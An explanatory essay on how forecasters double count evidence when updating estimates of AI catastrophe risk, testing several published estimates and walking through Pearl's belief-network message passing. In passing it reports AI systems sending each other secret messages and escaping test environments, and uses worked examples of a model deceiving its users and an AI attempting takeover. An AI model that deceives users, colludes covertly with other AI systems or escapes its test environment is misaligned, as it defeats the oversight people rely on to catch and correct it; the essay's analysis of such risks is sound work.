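A forecaster who keeps updating until the answer is known ends with zero uncertainty, so their total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, should on average equal their initial uncertainty. For someone starting at 16%, that is 16 × 84 = 1,344. The correct rise to 21.25% accounts for 2% of this expected total, and the double-counted rise to 27.7% accounts for 10%.

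Thomas Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, applied the same arithmetic to small changes. A forecaster who starts at 50% and always moves by one percentage point will need about 2,500 moves to reach certainty. If the evidence arrived evenly over ten years, that would be four or five moves a week. Frequent small changes to a risk estimate therefore don't indicate a problem by themselves.

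A reply to the post objected that evidence might not arrive evenly. If the only possible evidence were the disaster itself, and it had a 50% chance of happening in the next ten years, a sound estimate would typically change by about a tenth of a percentage point a week until the disaster happened or the ten years ran out. Another commenter expected the changes to come in bursts.

An estimate that swings back and forth is more suspicious. A sound forecaster whose estimate is 20% has at most a two in three chance of ever reaching 30%, and then at most a seven in eight chance of returning to 20%. The chance of making that round trip ten times is less than half a percent.

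### Is a steady rise a warning sign?

By the same reasoning, people should give their estimate at most a 50% chance of ever doubling and at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold. Someone whose estimate rises from 10% to 80% should have given that rise at most a one in eight chance beforehand, whether it happened in one jump or in seventy small steps.

That doesn't prove a mistake, because unlikely things happen. The test is also weak when applied to a group. If half of all forecasters double their estimates in the same year, they may all be reacting to one surprising event. And a reader is more likely to hear about the people who changed their minds than about those who didn't.

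A forecaster who keeps a bad estimate to look consistent will pass the test and still be wrong. Carlsmith instead soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. He doubted that new evidence could explain all of the change, and thought it best to say "oops" and move on.

The direction of the changes matters too. Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already believe. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should therefore expect to become calmer. The forecaster in the example had a 68% probability of doing so. If someone like this keeps getting more worried, they should look for the reason.

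An estimate of catastrophe risk can also rise steadily for sound reasons. Suppose you plan to drive somewhere this afternoon, with a 10% chance that the trip will be cancelled. As the time approaches and nobody cancels, your chance of having an accident today rises, even though you will probably be fine. Before you set off, it can rise by only about a ninth. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is likely and the danger small may gradually become slightly more worried as AGI gets closer.

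Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that steady trends in forecasts are normal. If you think Emmanuel Macron has a 60% chance of re-election, the next piece of news will probably be good for him and move you to 63%, but it might be bad and move you to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average is still 60%. Several good weeks in a row would therefore produce a steady rise without any mistake. Lewis says you need a forecaster's record on many questions to tell whether they are moving too slowly. Such a record can show, for example, whether events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, but no one can have one for the end of the world.

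*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* argues that an estimate can reasonably rise steadily. Some people see such a rise as timid and say that if you can tell where your estimate is heading, you should move it there now. The article gives the example of someone who believes that either AI will cause an apocalypse or somebody will find a way to make it safe. Each month without a solution makes the apocalypse slightly more likely, and a solution would make it much less likely. Jumping to the end of the trend would mean ignoring the chance of a solution.

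A comment on that post suggests that a trend may come from double counting, or "repeatedly updating on actually-not-independent information". This can happen when you hear one person after another say they have become convinced, and don't realise that they all saw the same evidence. The right response is then to undo some of the updates.

Suppose the forecaster hears about the same release again every month and multiplies the odds by 1.42 each time. Their estimate rises from 16% to 21.25%, 27.7%, 35.1% and 43.4%. They should go back to 21.25%, rather than follow the trend and jump to 90%.

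## What do published risk estimates show when tested?

Authors often publish a timeline without a risk estimate, or a risk estimate without the reasons behind it. A reader then can't tell whether the author used the same evidence twice. The verdict on each text below is *counted once*, *counted twice*, or, if the text doesn't settle the matter, *undecidable*. Of the eight verdicts, five are *undecidable*, three are *counted once*, and none is *counted twice*.

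### A mathematics benchmark in 2022

In July 2022 Eli Lifland reviewed two years of forecasting in *Personal forecasting retrospective*. Lifland and most other forecasters had badly underestimated how quickly language models would improve on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Partly because of this, Lifland came to expect "transformative AI" (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) sooner. Lifland raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 from a little over 10% to about 20%, and moved the date by which it had a 50% chance of arriving from 2060 to about 2050.

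Lifland wrote that the shorter timelines should also raise the risk of AI doom by 2100 "a bit", and guessed that the estimate would end up between 20% and 60%. Lifland later copied this passage into a reply to a reader of another of Lifland's own posts, *Reasons I’ve been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI risk* (2022). The reply added that most of the spread came from "working out my views and not the MATH breakthrough". The chain is short:

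MATH result → transformative AI expected sooner → slightly higher risk by 2100

Neither text links the MATH benchmark to the risk except through timelines, and Lifland ruled out the benchmark as the reason for an estimate as high as 60%. The benchmark was therefore *counted once*.

We can check whether "a bit" was the right size, because two months later Lifland published the risks by arrival period discussed earlier. Samotsvety (2022), a post by the forecasting group that Lifland helped to start, reports that by September Lifland gave transformative AI an 80% chance by 2100, up from about two thirds before MATH. For the table, we treat transformative AI and AGI as the same thing, use a 55% risk for every arrival before 2040, and spread the probability evenly between the dates Lifland gave. We also assume a 60% chance of arrival by 2060 after the update, which Lifland didn't state.

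| When advanced AI arrives | Risk if it arrives then | Chance before MATH | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 55% | 17% | 29% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 33% | 31% |
| 2060 to 2100 | 45% | 17% | 20% |
| After 2100, or never | not counted | 33% | 20% |
| **Risk by 2100** | | **33%** | **40%** |

Most of this seven-point rise comes from the 2100 deadline. Earlier timelines put more of the possible arrivals, and so more of the possible catastrophes, before that date. If we drop the deadline and give the last row a 45% risk as well, the total rises only from 48% to 49%. MATH probably accounts for less than seven points, because Lifland had other reasons for shortening the timelines, including Daniel Kokotajlo's work, and reached the 80% figure later. Even the full seven points is small compared with the 40-point range Lifland was still thinking through.

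In September, Lifland estimated a 35% chance of AI takeover by 2100. Dividing that by the 80% chance of transformative AI gives a conditional risk of 44%, slightly below the lowest figure in Lifland's table. The figures can be consistent because the table covers every existential catastrophe caused by AI, and takeover is only one kind. Lifland said elsewhere in the Samotsvety post that the other kinds were not negligible.

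It is less clear how MATH changed the dates. Lifland saw the result as evidence that larger versions of models like GPT might lead to AGI, and as a reason to trust Lifland's own scepticism a little less. These may be two separate reasons to change the dates, or the same reason described twice. Lifland didn't say how much each one contributed, and called the method "very brittle" because it relied on an intuitive adjustment for how surprising the result was. Any overlap would have occurred before the dates were used to estimate risk.

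Lifland considered shared evidence in the same reply. The reader had argued that Eliezer Yudkowsky's past overconfidence was no evidence against the more moderate views of people at Open Philanthropy. Lifland thought it was weak evidence because Yudkowsky had influenced those views, which made them "not entirely independent".

Lifland's estimate is similarly connected to the Samotsvety group's. The group's 25% chance of AI takeover by 2100 combines the estimates of eleven forecasters, apparently including Lifland. They had discussed Carlsmith's report on AI risk over several weekly meetings, and Lifland had already changed some views after hearing the others' opinions. A reader who averaged Lifland's 35% with the group's 25% as if they were separate opinions would count Lifland, and much of that discussion, twice. The group's figure is *undecidable* because the post doesn't give the forecasters'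 reasons.

### Eleven claims about doom in 2026

Liam Robins, the author of *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, gives a probability for nearly every step, which makes the post much easier to test. There are two ways to reach doom in Robins's model. A superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) may try to take over, with nobody able to stop it. Or it may not try, and the future may go badly anyway. The August 2026 figures combine like this:

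- Superintelligence exists: 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405
- It exists and tries to take over: 0.9405 × 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4749
- Doom: 0.4749 × 0.7 × 0.99 + (0.9405 − 0.4749) × 0.2 = 0.4222, or 42.22%

In the second line, 0.99 is the chance that AI can be a physical threat, 0.85 that intelligence doesn't bring moral goodness, 0.75 that the AI wants to expand its power, and 0.8 that nobody works out how to control it. In the third, 0.7 is the chance that people fail to stop the AI, 0.99 that it doesn't spare them, and 0.2 that things go badly without a takeover attempt.

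The same calculation with the previous year's figures gives 37.54%. Robins changed only three of them:

| Step | 2025 | 2026 | Main reasons | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2040 | 85% | 95% | Better AI agents, breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science | +4.4 points |
| Intelligence doesn't bring moral goodness | 70% | 85% | AI systems doing things they admitted were wrong, and a shift in Robins's philosophical views | +5.0 points |
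| People fail to stop a rogue AI | 80% | 70% | Visible incidents that got a response | −4.7 points |

The last column changes one figure at a time, from top to bottom. A different order would divide the rise among the changes slightly differently. The second and third changes nearly cancel each other out, so the total rise is about the same as from the first change alone.

Recent incidents appear in both of the steps that cancel out. Robins treats the AI systems' misconduct, which included sending each other secret messages, as fairly weak evidence that intelligence doesn't make an AI good. Robins treats the response to that misconduct as a reason to hope that people would stop a rogue AI.

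An event should change the estimate for each step it gives evidence about, even if that means changing several. If a fire breaks out in a kitchen and the sprinklers put it out, the insurer learns that the wiring is bad and that the sprinklers work, so they should raise their estimate of the chance of another fire and lower their estimate of the chance that it destroys the building. The probability of a whole chain of steps after an event is the probability of the first step given the event, times the probability of the second step given the event and the first step, and so on.

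A development has to add new information at each step of an estimate where it is used. Robins asks whether people will stop an AI that is already rogue, so the fact that models misbehaved has no further bearing on the answer. How quickly people noticed the misbehavior and what they did about it are still relevant, and Robins relies on that response. If Robins had instead become less hopeful about stopping a rogue AI just because models had shown a willingness to break rules, the same conduct would have raised the risk estimate twice.

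Robins also avoided an overlap between two claims in the list. One was that companies have a safe process for developing AI, and the other was that AI's abilities will grow at a manageable pace. Robins thought the second basically repeated the first and gave them a single probability. Someone who lowered separate probabilities for both after a frightening release could have counted the release twice without noticing.

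The incidents come up a third time when Robins stops deferring to insiders. In 2025 Robins had lowered the estimate because AI developers and senior officials seemed calm. By August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that they couldn't prevent their models from escaping test environments and causing harm, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement calling for government intervention to pace progress. But Robins also decided that deferring to insiders had been naive from the start, which would be reason enough to stop. Robins also only removed the 2025 reduction. Raising the estimate further because insiders were now alarmed would have risked counting the incidents again, since insiders were partly reacting to them.

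The use of the incidents therefore looks sound, but the use of progress in mathematics is harder to judge. Robins treats that progress as a reason to expect AGI by 2040 and also, citing the Mathematical Olympiad, as a reason to trust superforecasters less. These can be separate lessons, but as described earlier, trusting superforecasters less may correct for a surprise they had already taken into account.

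This matters more than any of the three steps in the table. Robins gave the superforecasters' 0.88% a weight of 60%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Cutting the weight from 80% to 60% added 8.3 points, but Robins doesn't say how much of the cut was due to the Olympiad. The verdict for the whole post is *undecidable*.

To rule out an overlap, Robins would have to say what weight the superforecasters would have received if nobody had asked them about the Olympiad, and why they had raised their estimates since the earlier surveys. It would also help if Robins said how much of the change in the step about morality came from the incidents. Robins attributes part of that change to a shift in "vibes" about whether objective moral truths exist, and readers can't check the size of the incidents' effect without separating the two.

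Robins says that most of the rise from last year's 3.38% came from changing the method, and the figures support this. Applying the new method to last year's 37.54% gives 15.5%, so the three changed steps account for only 1.9 of the 14 points. A reader who saw only the two headline figures might think that a year of AI developments had made catastrophe five times as likely.

The weighted average also combines estimates of two different events, which is a separate problem from double counting. The superforecasters estimated the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. About 9.3 points of Robins's 42.22% come from futures that go badly without an attempted takeover, and some of those might not kill anyone. Leaving out those 9.3 points would lower the final estimate to 13.7%.

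### The same author's reassurance in 2025

Robins's earlier estimate is a good test for double counting that makes the risk look too low, because three separate reasons for expecting less risk together reduced it by more than 90%. The figures need checking first, because Robins now quotes a model estimate of 37.5% and a final estimate of 3.38%, but one copy of the 2025 post gives 30.63% and 2.76%.

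The whole difference comes from the probability given to one claim, that AI won't try to conquer the universe. It is 50% in the copy and 25% in the 2026 post, which describes 25% as the "same as before". The model gives the copy's 30.63%, apart from rounding, with the first value and 37.54% with the second. Robins seems to have changed the claim after first publishing the post. Someone who compared 30.63% with the 2026 estimate of 42.22% would think the year's news had added 11.6 points rather than 4.7.

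Robins thought the model's answer "seemed far too high" and multiplied it by three numbers:

- 0.75, because no past prediction of the end of the world had come true
- 0.2, because superforecasters thought the risk was tiny
- 0.6, because AI developers and government officials didn't seem worried

Together they come to 0.09, and 37.54% × 0.09 is 3.38%. Robins called these numbers Bayes factors, which is another name for likelihood ratios, but those should multiply the odds, not the probability. Multiplying the odds instead gives a probability of 5.1%. A reader noticed that Robins's method could never give an answer above 9%, even if the eleven claims implied that doom was certain.

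The chain has three lines into the same estimate:

- failed predictions of doom → lower risk
- superforecasters' low estimates → lower risk
- calm insiders → lower risk

The superforecasters had probably considered the failed predictions too, and they could see that companies were still building AI. If both facts had already lowered their estimates by the right amount, Robins should have used only the factor of 0.2, which, applied to the odds, gives a risk of 10.7%. In that case, double counting would have cut the estimated risk by about half.

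The post doesn't describe the superforecasters' reasoning in enough detail to show that this happened. They might have reached their low estimates mainly by doubting that AI would improve quickly. The verdict is *undecidable*, though there are more grounds for suspicion here than in 2026, because Robins never explains why the three reasons should count separately.

Robins's earlier beliefs may also have led to double counting. Before writing the post, Robins thought the risk was between 1% and 5%, and was pleased but wary when the answer fell in the middle of that range. If superforecasters' views had helped form that belief, and the belief then influenced how large a reduction seemed reasonable, those views would have counted more than once. Robins warned readers about confirmation bias and denied having aimed for the answer.

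The superforecasters' average in the 2025 post was 0.12%, but one commenter said the study had deliberately sought out forecasters who were sceptical about AI risk. If so, their low figure would be weak evidence of what superforecasters in general believed, and the reduction could be too large even if Robins had counted everything exactly once.

### GPT-5 and a longer wait

The public reaction to GPT-5 in August 2025 seems likely to include a disappointment that somebody counted twice. The nearest example here is the statement discussed earlier, in which David Sacks argued from the state of AI after the launch that the "doomer" predictions had failed. But the statement doesn't give a date for advanced AI or a probability of catastrophe, before or after the launch, so the case is *undecidable*.

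Ryan Greenblatt's Redwood Research post on GPT-5 is much more exact about dates. Greenblatt thought that by the start of 2028 AI was unlikely to reach 80% reliability on tasks that take a person a month. Even if it did, Greenblatt doubted that companies could get from there to fully automated AI research in the time left. Most of the remaining ways to reach full automation before 2028 would need a large breakthrough.

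GPT-5 also fitted an existing trend in the length of tasks that AI could do. Greenblatt saw a reasonable case that this should make people more confident in the trend, and so raise the chance of full automation by 2033, but in the end gave more weight to the absence of unusually fast progress. The example still shows how one set of results could support opposite changes to estimates for different years. Describing the results only as "disappointing" would hide that and make it easier to lower every estimate at once.

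The chain in Greenblatt's argument ends at the date:

no unusually fast progress in 2025 → less chance of full automation by 2028

The verdict is *counted once*, but it applies only to Greenblatt's dates. A reader who wanted to estimate catastrophe risk from those dates would have to supply the conditional risks, and any double count would come from the reader's figures.

### A sudden update in 2026

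The same is true of a post whose estimate moved in the opposite direction. In 2026 Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its author's estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. (SWE stands for software engineering.) The post calls the estimates "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning they might well change on further thought.

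The post's two main updates are the higher chance of full automation and the expectation that AI will do much better in the short term on very large programming tasks, if the results are easy to check and the work doesn't need many new ideas. The author expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have an even chance of completing some such tasks that would take a person years or decades.

The second update may be part of the reason for the first, because better programming is one of the things that could make AI research easier to automate. A reader who treats them as two separate reasons for alarm could easily count one development twice. Progress on tasks that are easy to check is also weaker evidence about research where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right.

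Suppose a reader accepts the new forecast, treats automation by the end of 2028 as early arrival, and borrows the conditional risks from the worked example, 30% for early arrival and 10% for late. If we take "a little under 30%" to be 29%, their risk of catastrophe rises from 13% to 15.8%. If they then look at the programming results, feel alarmed, and multiply the odds of catastrophe by the same ratio again, they reach 19.1%. The verdict on the post is *counted once*, because it has no such second step and gives no risk estimate that one could change.

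### A warning between readers

People who discuss AI online sometimes warn each other about this kind of mistake. In one discussion of language models, a reader complained that people in the public debate ignored exponential growth, compared AI to the tractor, or dismissed the warnings because they came from "geeks". Another reader replied that anyone who updated their P(doom) "every time people are not rational" might be double-counting.

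This is the Freedonian's mistake from earlier. If someone's estimate already assumes that people will reason badly about AI, one more bad argument should hardly change it. They would have reason to worry more if the debate turned out worse than they expected, and less if it turned out better.

It isn't clear that the first reader made the mistake. They mentioned only one update, that more people might now see the problem. That sounds more like a reason for hope, and they gave no estimate of risk before or after it. The reply was a fair general warning, but the verdict on the complaint is *undecidable*.

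### How common is the error?

Nobody seems to have measured how often published estimates count a release twice. We can't infer the rate from these texts, because they are a handful of examples from people who explain their reasoning unusually well. Someone who double counts without writing anything down would never appear among them.

Surveys that ask for both a date and a risk don't settle whether people count one development twice. In a February 2026 survey of 59 people working on existential risk, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, but the correlation between the year and the risk was weak, at −0.25. We would expect some link like this from people who count everything once and think early arrival is more dangerous. A link could also appear because people who worry more about AI pay more attention to signs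 that it is coming soon.

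## How does a belief network count each observation once?

A belief network is a diagram, with probability tables, that shows which uncertain quantities depend directly on which others. In the 1980s, Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed how to update such a network without counting any observation twice. His method addressed a weakness of rule-based programs such as MYCIN, which could not detect whether two rules used the same evidence.

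### Three nodes and two arrows

The *nodes* in the forecaster's network are the arrival date of advanced AI, the release, and catastrophe. Arrows run from the date to both the release and catastrophe. A node's *parents* are the nodes with arrows pointing to it. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states.

| Node | Parent | Table |
|---|---|---|
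| Arrival date | none | 0.3 early, 0.7 late |
| Release | arrival date | 0.6 if early, 0.2 if late |
| Catastrophe | arrival date | 0.3 if early, 0.1 if late |

Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of any complete combination of outcomes. Early arrival, the release and a catastrophe together have a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.054. Three yes-or-no quantities have eight combinations, whose probabilities add up to 1, so specifying them directly would take seven numbers, while the network needs five.

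The arrow runs from the date to the release, even though the forecaster reasons from the release to the date. Pearl and Russell, in *Bayesian Networks*, stress that arrows describe the world and that reasoning can follow them in either direction. An arrival date in the future can't cause a release today, but Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, also allows arrows that stand only for a statistical connection. Here the date is a stand-in for how fast AI is progressing.

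The most important feature of the diagram is that it has no arrow between the release and catastrophe. This means that once you know the date, learning about the release doesn't change the probability of catastrophe. In Pearl and Russell's example, the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Both affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. They draw no arrow from season to slipperiness because the season affects slipperiness only through wetness. If the pavement could freeze, they would add one.

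The conditional independence that a missing arrow represents holds whatever numbers are in the tables. If the forecaster's 0.6 should have been 0.5, their answer will be wrong, but they still won't have counted the release twice. Pearl thought this suited the way people think, since they find it much easier to judge whether two things are related than to estimate how strongly.

### Passing the messages by hand

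In Pearl's method, each node sends its neighbours *messages*, which are short lists of numbers. The release has happened, so its node sends the date node the probability of the release given each date, which is 0.6 for early and 0.2 for late. The date node multiplies these by its own prior probabilities, 0.3 and 0.7, to get 0.18 and 0.14. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become the same 56.25% and 43.75% as before.

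The date node then passes these two probabilities to the catastrophe node, whose table converts them into a risk of 21.25%, as in the original calculation.

To see the update as a likelihood ratio, we can reverse one arrow so that it runs from catastrophe to the date. The new diagram is equivalent to the old one. By a theorem in Pearl (2014), *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, two diagrams are equivalent if they link the same pairs of nodes and have the same places where arrows from two unlinked nodes meet. Our two diagrams link the same pairs, and neither has a place where such arrows meet.

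The tables do change. Catastrophe now has no parent, so its table holds the starting risk of 16%. The date's table gives the chance of early arrival as 0.09 ÷ 0.16 = 56.25% if there is going to be a catastrophe and 0.21 ÷ 0.84 = 25% if there isn't. (It is a coincidence that the first figure equals the chance of early arrival after the release.)

Weinman, in *Inference in Bayesian Networks with Belief Propagation*, gives the formula for a message from a node to its parent. For each state of the parent, the node multiplies its table by what it has heard from its own children, and adds up the results:

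- If there is going to be a catastrophe: 0.5625 × 0.6 + 0.4375 × 0.2 = 0.425
- If there isn't: 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3

The date node sends these two numbers to the catastrophe node. The release affects the risk only through their ratio, which is about 1.42. Multiplying the starting odds of 16 to 84 by this ratio raises the risk from 16% to 21.25%. A forecaster who still feels that the release should count for more would have to change a probability table or add an arrow to the network.

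### What a message leaves out

When nodes in a belief network update each other, they could count the same observation more than once. Pearl described this danger in his 1982 paper *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines*. Stronger belief in a hypothesis makes us expect certain evidence more, and greater confidence in that evidence strengthens the hypothesis, so two nodes could keep raising each other's probabilities forever.

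To avoid double counting, each message to a neighbour leaves out whatever that neighbour sent. UMBC's *Message Passing/Belief Propagation*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with soldiers in a line who want to count themselves but can each speak only to the soldiers next to them. The soldier at the front says "one" to the soldier behind, and the soldier at the back says "one" to the soldier in front. Anyone who hears a number from one side adds one and says the result to the other side. Each soldier can then find the total by adding the numbers from both sides, plus one for themselves.

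Suppose five soldiers stand in a line. The second soldier hears "one" from the front and "three" from behind, and correctly gets 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. If the third soldier instead tells the second soldier the full total, "five", the second soldier gets 1 + 5 + 1 = 7, because that total already includes the first two soldiers.

A forecaster could make the same mistake with the risk of catastrophe by reasoning that catastrophe now looks more likely, that catastrophes are more common when AI comes early, and that early arrival must therefore be more likely too. If they treated the 1.42 as new evidence of catastrophe, the chance of early arrival would rise from 56.25% to 58.1%. That would raise the risk to 21.6%, and they could then repeat the argument. In the network, the message from the catastrophe node to the date node leaves out everything that came from the date node. Since nobody has observed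 whether there will be a catastrophe, the message is 1 for early and 1 for late, and the chance of early arrival stays at 56.25%.

Even someone who knows the rule can easily make this mistake. Pearl's 1986 article works through a murder trial with three suspects, whose starting chances of being the killer are 80%, 10% and 10%. A fingerprint report sends the "killer" node the values 0.75, 0.61 and 0.54, which raises the first suspect's chance to 84%. The first suspect then produces a strong alibi, with values of 0.1, 1 and 1. Multiplying the starting chances by both sets of values gives 0.06, 0.061 and 0.054, so the first suspect's chance should fall to 34.3%.

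Pearl printed 40.4%. You get exactly that figure if you start from the 84%, which already includes the fingerprints, and multiply by the fingerprint message again along with the alibi. The article's formulas are correct, and on the next page Pearl warns against sending information back to the node it came from, because this would count the same evidence twice.

### Dividing by the previous message

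Another version of the method stores the last message sent across each link, starting with a value of 1. When a new message arrives, the receiving node multiplies its belief by the new message divided by the stored one, then stores the new message in its place (McCallum, *Belief Update Message Passing*).

When the release node first sends 0.6 and 0.2, the date node divides each by 1, so the update is the same as before. If the release node sends the same message again, the date node multiplies early arrival by 0.6 ÷ 0.6 and late arrival by 0.2 ÷ 0.2. Both ratios are 1, so repeating the message has no effect, no matter how many times it is sent.

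The rule also works for corrections. Suppose the forecaster learns that the model is less impressive than the first reports suggested, and decides that its release had a 30% chance, rather than 20%, if advanced AI is coming late. The new message is 0.6 and 0.3. Dividing it by the recorded message, 0.6 and 0.2, gives 1 and 1.5, and multiplying 0.18 and 0.14 by these gives 0.18 and 0.21. The chance of early arrival falls to 46.2% and the risk of catastrophe to 19.2%, the same results as if the forecaster had used the corrected figures from the start.

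In this version, messages in both directions share one record, which prevents a node from counting its own evidence again. With the original figures, the date node can now send its full belief, 0.18 and 0.14, back to the release node. Dividing by the recorded 0.6 and 0.2 leaves 0.3 and 0.7, the probabilities of early and late arrival before the release was taken into account. Similarly, the third soldier could say "five" as long as the second remembered having said "two" and subtracted it.

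A forecaster without software can copy this by writing down how much each development has contributed to their estimate. Suppose they wrote "release: three to one for early arrival" and then read a long article about the release. If they now think it deserves four to one, they should multiply their odds by 4/3. If they still think it deserves three to one, they should leave their odds unchanged, even if the article was alarming. Pearl suggested that people keep a similar breakdown of their reasons in their heads, which lets them go back and revise an assumption.

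As McCallum points out, division can't recover a number that someone has multiplied by zero. If a forecaster rounds the chance of late arrival down to zero, correcting the message won't restore it, and they have to return to the original tables.

### Adding the direct route

If the forecaster thinks the release is evidence about catastrophe in some way besides through the date, they can add an arrow from catastrophe to the release. The date is still a parent of catastrophe, but the release now has two parents, so its table needs four probabilities instead of two, one for each combination of date and catastrophe.

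The table below shows two ways of filling them in. In the first, the release bears on catastrophe risk only through the arrival date. In the second, the observation is that the model is released and that testers find it deceiving its users. As before, whatever the arrival date, that finding has a 60% chance if there is going to be a catastrophe and a 50% chance if there isn't. The first entry in the last column is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

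| Date and outcome | Chance beforehand | Probability of the release, timeline route only | Probability of the release and the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, catastrophe | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Early, no catastrophe | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Late, catastrophe | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Late, no catastrophe | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| **Risk afterwards** | | **21.25%** | **24.5%** |

The risk is found by multiplying each row's prior probability by the probability of the observation in that row, then dividing the sum of the products for the two catastrophe rows by the sum for all four.

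A forecaster filling in these four numbers will find it hard to miss a double count, because the task amounts to the hold-the-date test. For the first two rows, the forecaster estimates how likely the release was in two worlds with the same early date, one heading for catastrophe and one not. If they see no reason for the numbers within each pair to differ, they enter 0.6 twice and 0.2 twice, the new arrow has no effect, and the risk stays at 21.25%.

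To reach the double-counted 27.7%, someone would have to enter something like 0.6 and 0.42 for early arrival, and 0.2 and 0.14 for late. The network would accept those numbers, but a reader could see them and ask why a safe world with the same arrival date was so much less likely to produce this model.

The table's answer of 24.5% is slightly higher than the 24.3% calculated earlier because the earlier calculation assumed that the finding left the chance of early arrival at 56.25%. With these four numbers, catastrophe is more common when AI comes early, so a sign of catastrophe is also a weak sign of early arrival and raises its chance to 57.2%. For the finding to have no bearing on the date, the last two entries would have to be about 0.125 and 0.104, and the risk would then be 24.3%. Multiplying the odds of catastrophe by 1.2 gives exactly the right answer for the table as it stands.

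### When the diagram contains a loop

The third arrow creates a *loop* in the forecaster's diagram, because the release now leads to catastrophe both directly and through the date. Leaving out what a neighbour sent no longer guarantees that each observation counts once, because a message can come back by another route.

Soldiers standing in a ring have no front or back, so nobody can start the count. If one of them says "one" to the next anyway, the number grows as it goes around and comes back to the soldier who started it. The soldiers then begin counting the whole ring a second time, even though nobody has passed a number back to the neighbour who gave it.

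Simple message passing overcounts in the following small loop. Two groups of testers use the same testing tool, and each reports that a new model deceives its users. Before the reports, there was a 50% chance that the model deceives and a 50% chance that the tool works. A working tool flags 90% of deceptive models and 10% of honest ones, while a broken one flags 90% of each kind. Each report has two parents, whether the model deceives and whether the tool works, so the four arrows form a loop.

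A single report has a 90% chance of occurring if the model deceives and a 50% chance, the average of 10% and 90%, if the model is honest. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.8, which raises the chance that the model deceives from 50% to 64.3%.

In the first round of message passing, each report sends the honesty node the values 0.9 and 0.5. The node multiplies the two reports' messages and reaches 76.4%. But each report averages separately over the state of the tool, as if the groups had used different tools that might break independently. *A Constraint Propagation Approach to Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) explains that passing on such averages amounts to counting the prior information twice when one uncertain quantity affects a node by two paths.

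If the messages keep going around, they make the tool look more likely to be broken, which weakens both reports, and the estimate settles at 70.3% instead of the correct 66.4%. The second report should raise the estimate by about two percentage points, but simple message passing raises it by six.

One way to get the right answer is to reason by cases, which Pearl calls *conditioning*. If the tool works, two reports of deception make it 98.8% likely that the model deceives. If the tool is broken, the reports provide no information, and the chance stays at 50%. Two positive reports also lower the chance that the tool works, to 33.6%. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives a 66.4% chance that the model deceives. The averaging happens only once, at the end. *Updating Probabilities in Multiply-Connected Belief Networks* (2013) applies the same method where new evidence reaches a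 node through several pathways. Fixing the state of one well-chosen node is enough to break the loop.

### Merging nodes

The other way is to merge the two nodes that the reports share. Honesty and the tool become one node with four states, each with a 25% chance, and both reports are its children. There is now only one path between any two nodes. Each report sends the merged node four numbers:

| State of the merged node | Each report's message | Product of both |
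|---|---|---|
| Model deceives, tool works | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Model deceives, tool broken | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Model honest, tool works | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Model honest, tool broken | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The two deceptive states make up 1.62 of the total of 2.44, which is 66.4%. The table for the direct route did the same thing with date and catastrophe, treating them as one node with four states. (Simple message passing happens to give the right answer there as well, because the finding has the same likelihood ratio for both dates.)

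The *junction tree*, also called a clique tree, extends this to networks of any shape. Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published the method in 1988. It groups the nodes into overlapping clusters and arranges the clusters with only one path between any two. Pearl describes how evidence then moves from cluster to cluster until neighbouring clusters have the same probabilities for the nodes they share. For the two reports, one cluster holds the first report, the model's honesty and the tool, and the other holds the second report and the same two nodes. The list of four numbers passes between the clusters, which preserves the connection between honesty and the tool.

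Large clusters take much more computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no node added. A cluster of ten such nodes has 1,024 combinations, and a cluster of thirty has more than a billion. Daphne Koller, in a chapter of *Heuristics, Probability and Causality* (2010), edited by Dechter, Geffner and Halpern, gives the example of a square grid of the kind used to analyse images, where some cluster must contain at least as many nodes as the grid has rows. No known method avoids this problem for every network, and few computer scientists expect to find one, because exact updating is NP-hard in general.

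For that reason engineers often run simple message passing on diagrams with loops and accept an approximate answer. Koller recounts that researchers had largely abandoned this idea until the 1990s, when it turned out to be what made turbo codes work. These codes were a new and remarkably good way of correcting errors in transmitted data. Weiss's *Correctness of Local Probability Propagation in Graphical Models with Loops* helps explain the success. It shows that for one class of diagrams with loops, the method finds the single most probable combination of states but gives the wrong probabilities for individual nodes. That is enough to recover a message, because the receiver only wants to know what the sender most likely wrote. It is much less useful for judging whether a risk is 21% or 28%. Kirkley, Cantwell and Newman (2020) have since derived a version that copes with short loops.

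A forecaster has little reason to accept the approximation. Five arrival periods combined with catastrophe or no catastrophe make ten states, which fit in a spreadsheet. Even putting all eleven claims in Liam Robins's estimate into one cluster would give only 2,048 combinations, although that table would be tedious to fill in by hand.

Loops between people are harder to handle. *Agent-Encapsulated Bayesian Networks and the Rumor Problem* (2010) considers agents who each have their own network and send one another probabilities. One person's evidence can then reach another by two routes, as in the hearsay experiments, even if everyone's own diagram is correct. Merging nodes can't help until someone finds out who talked to whom.

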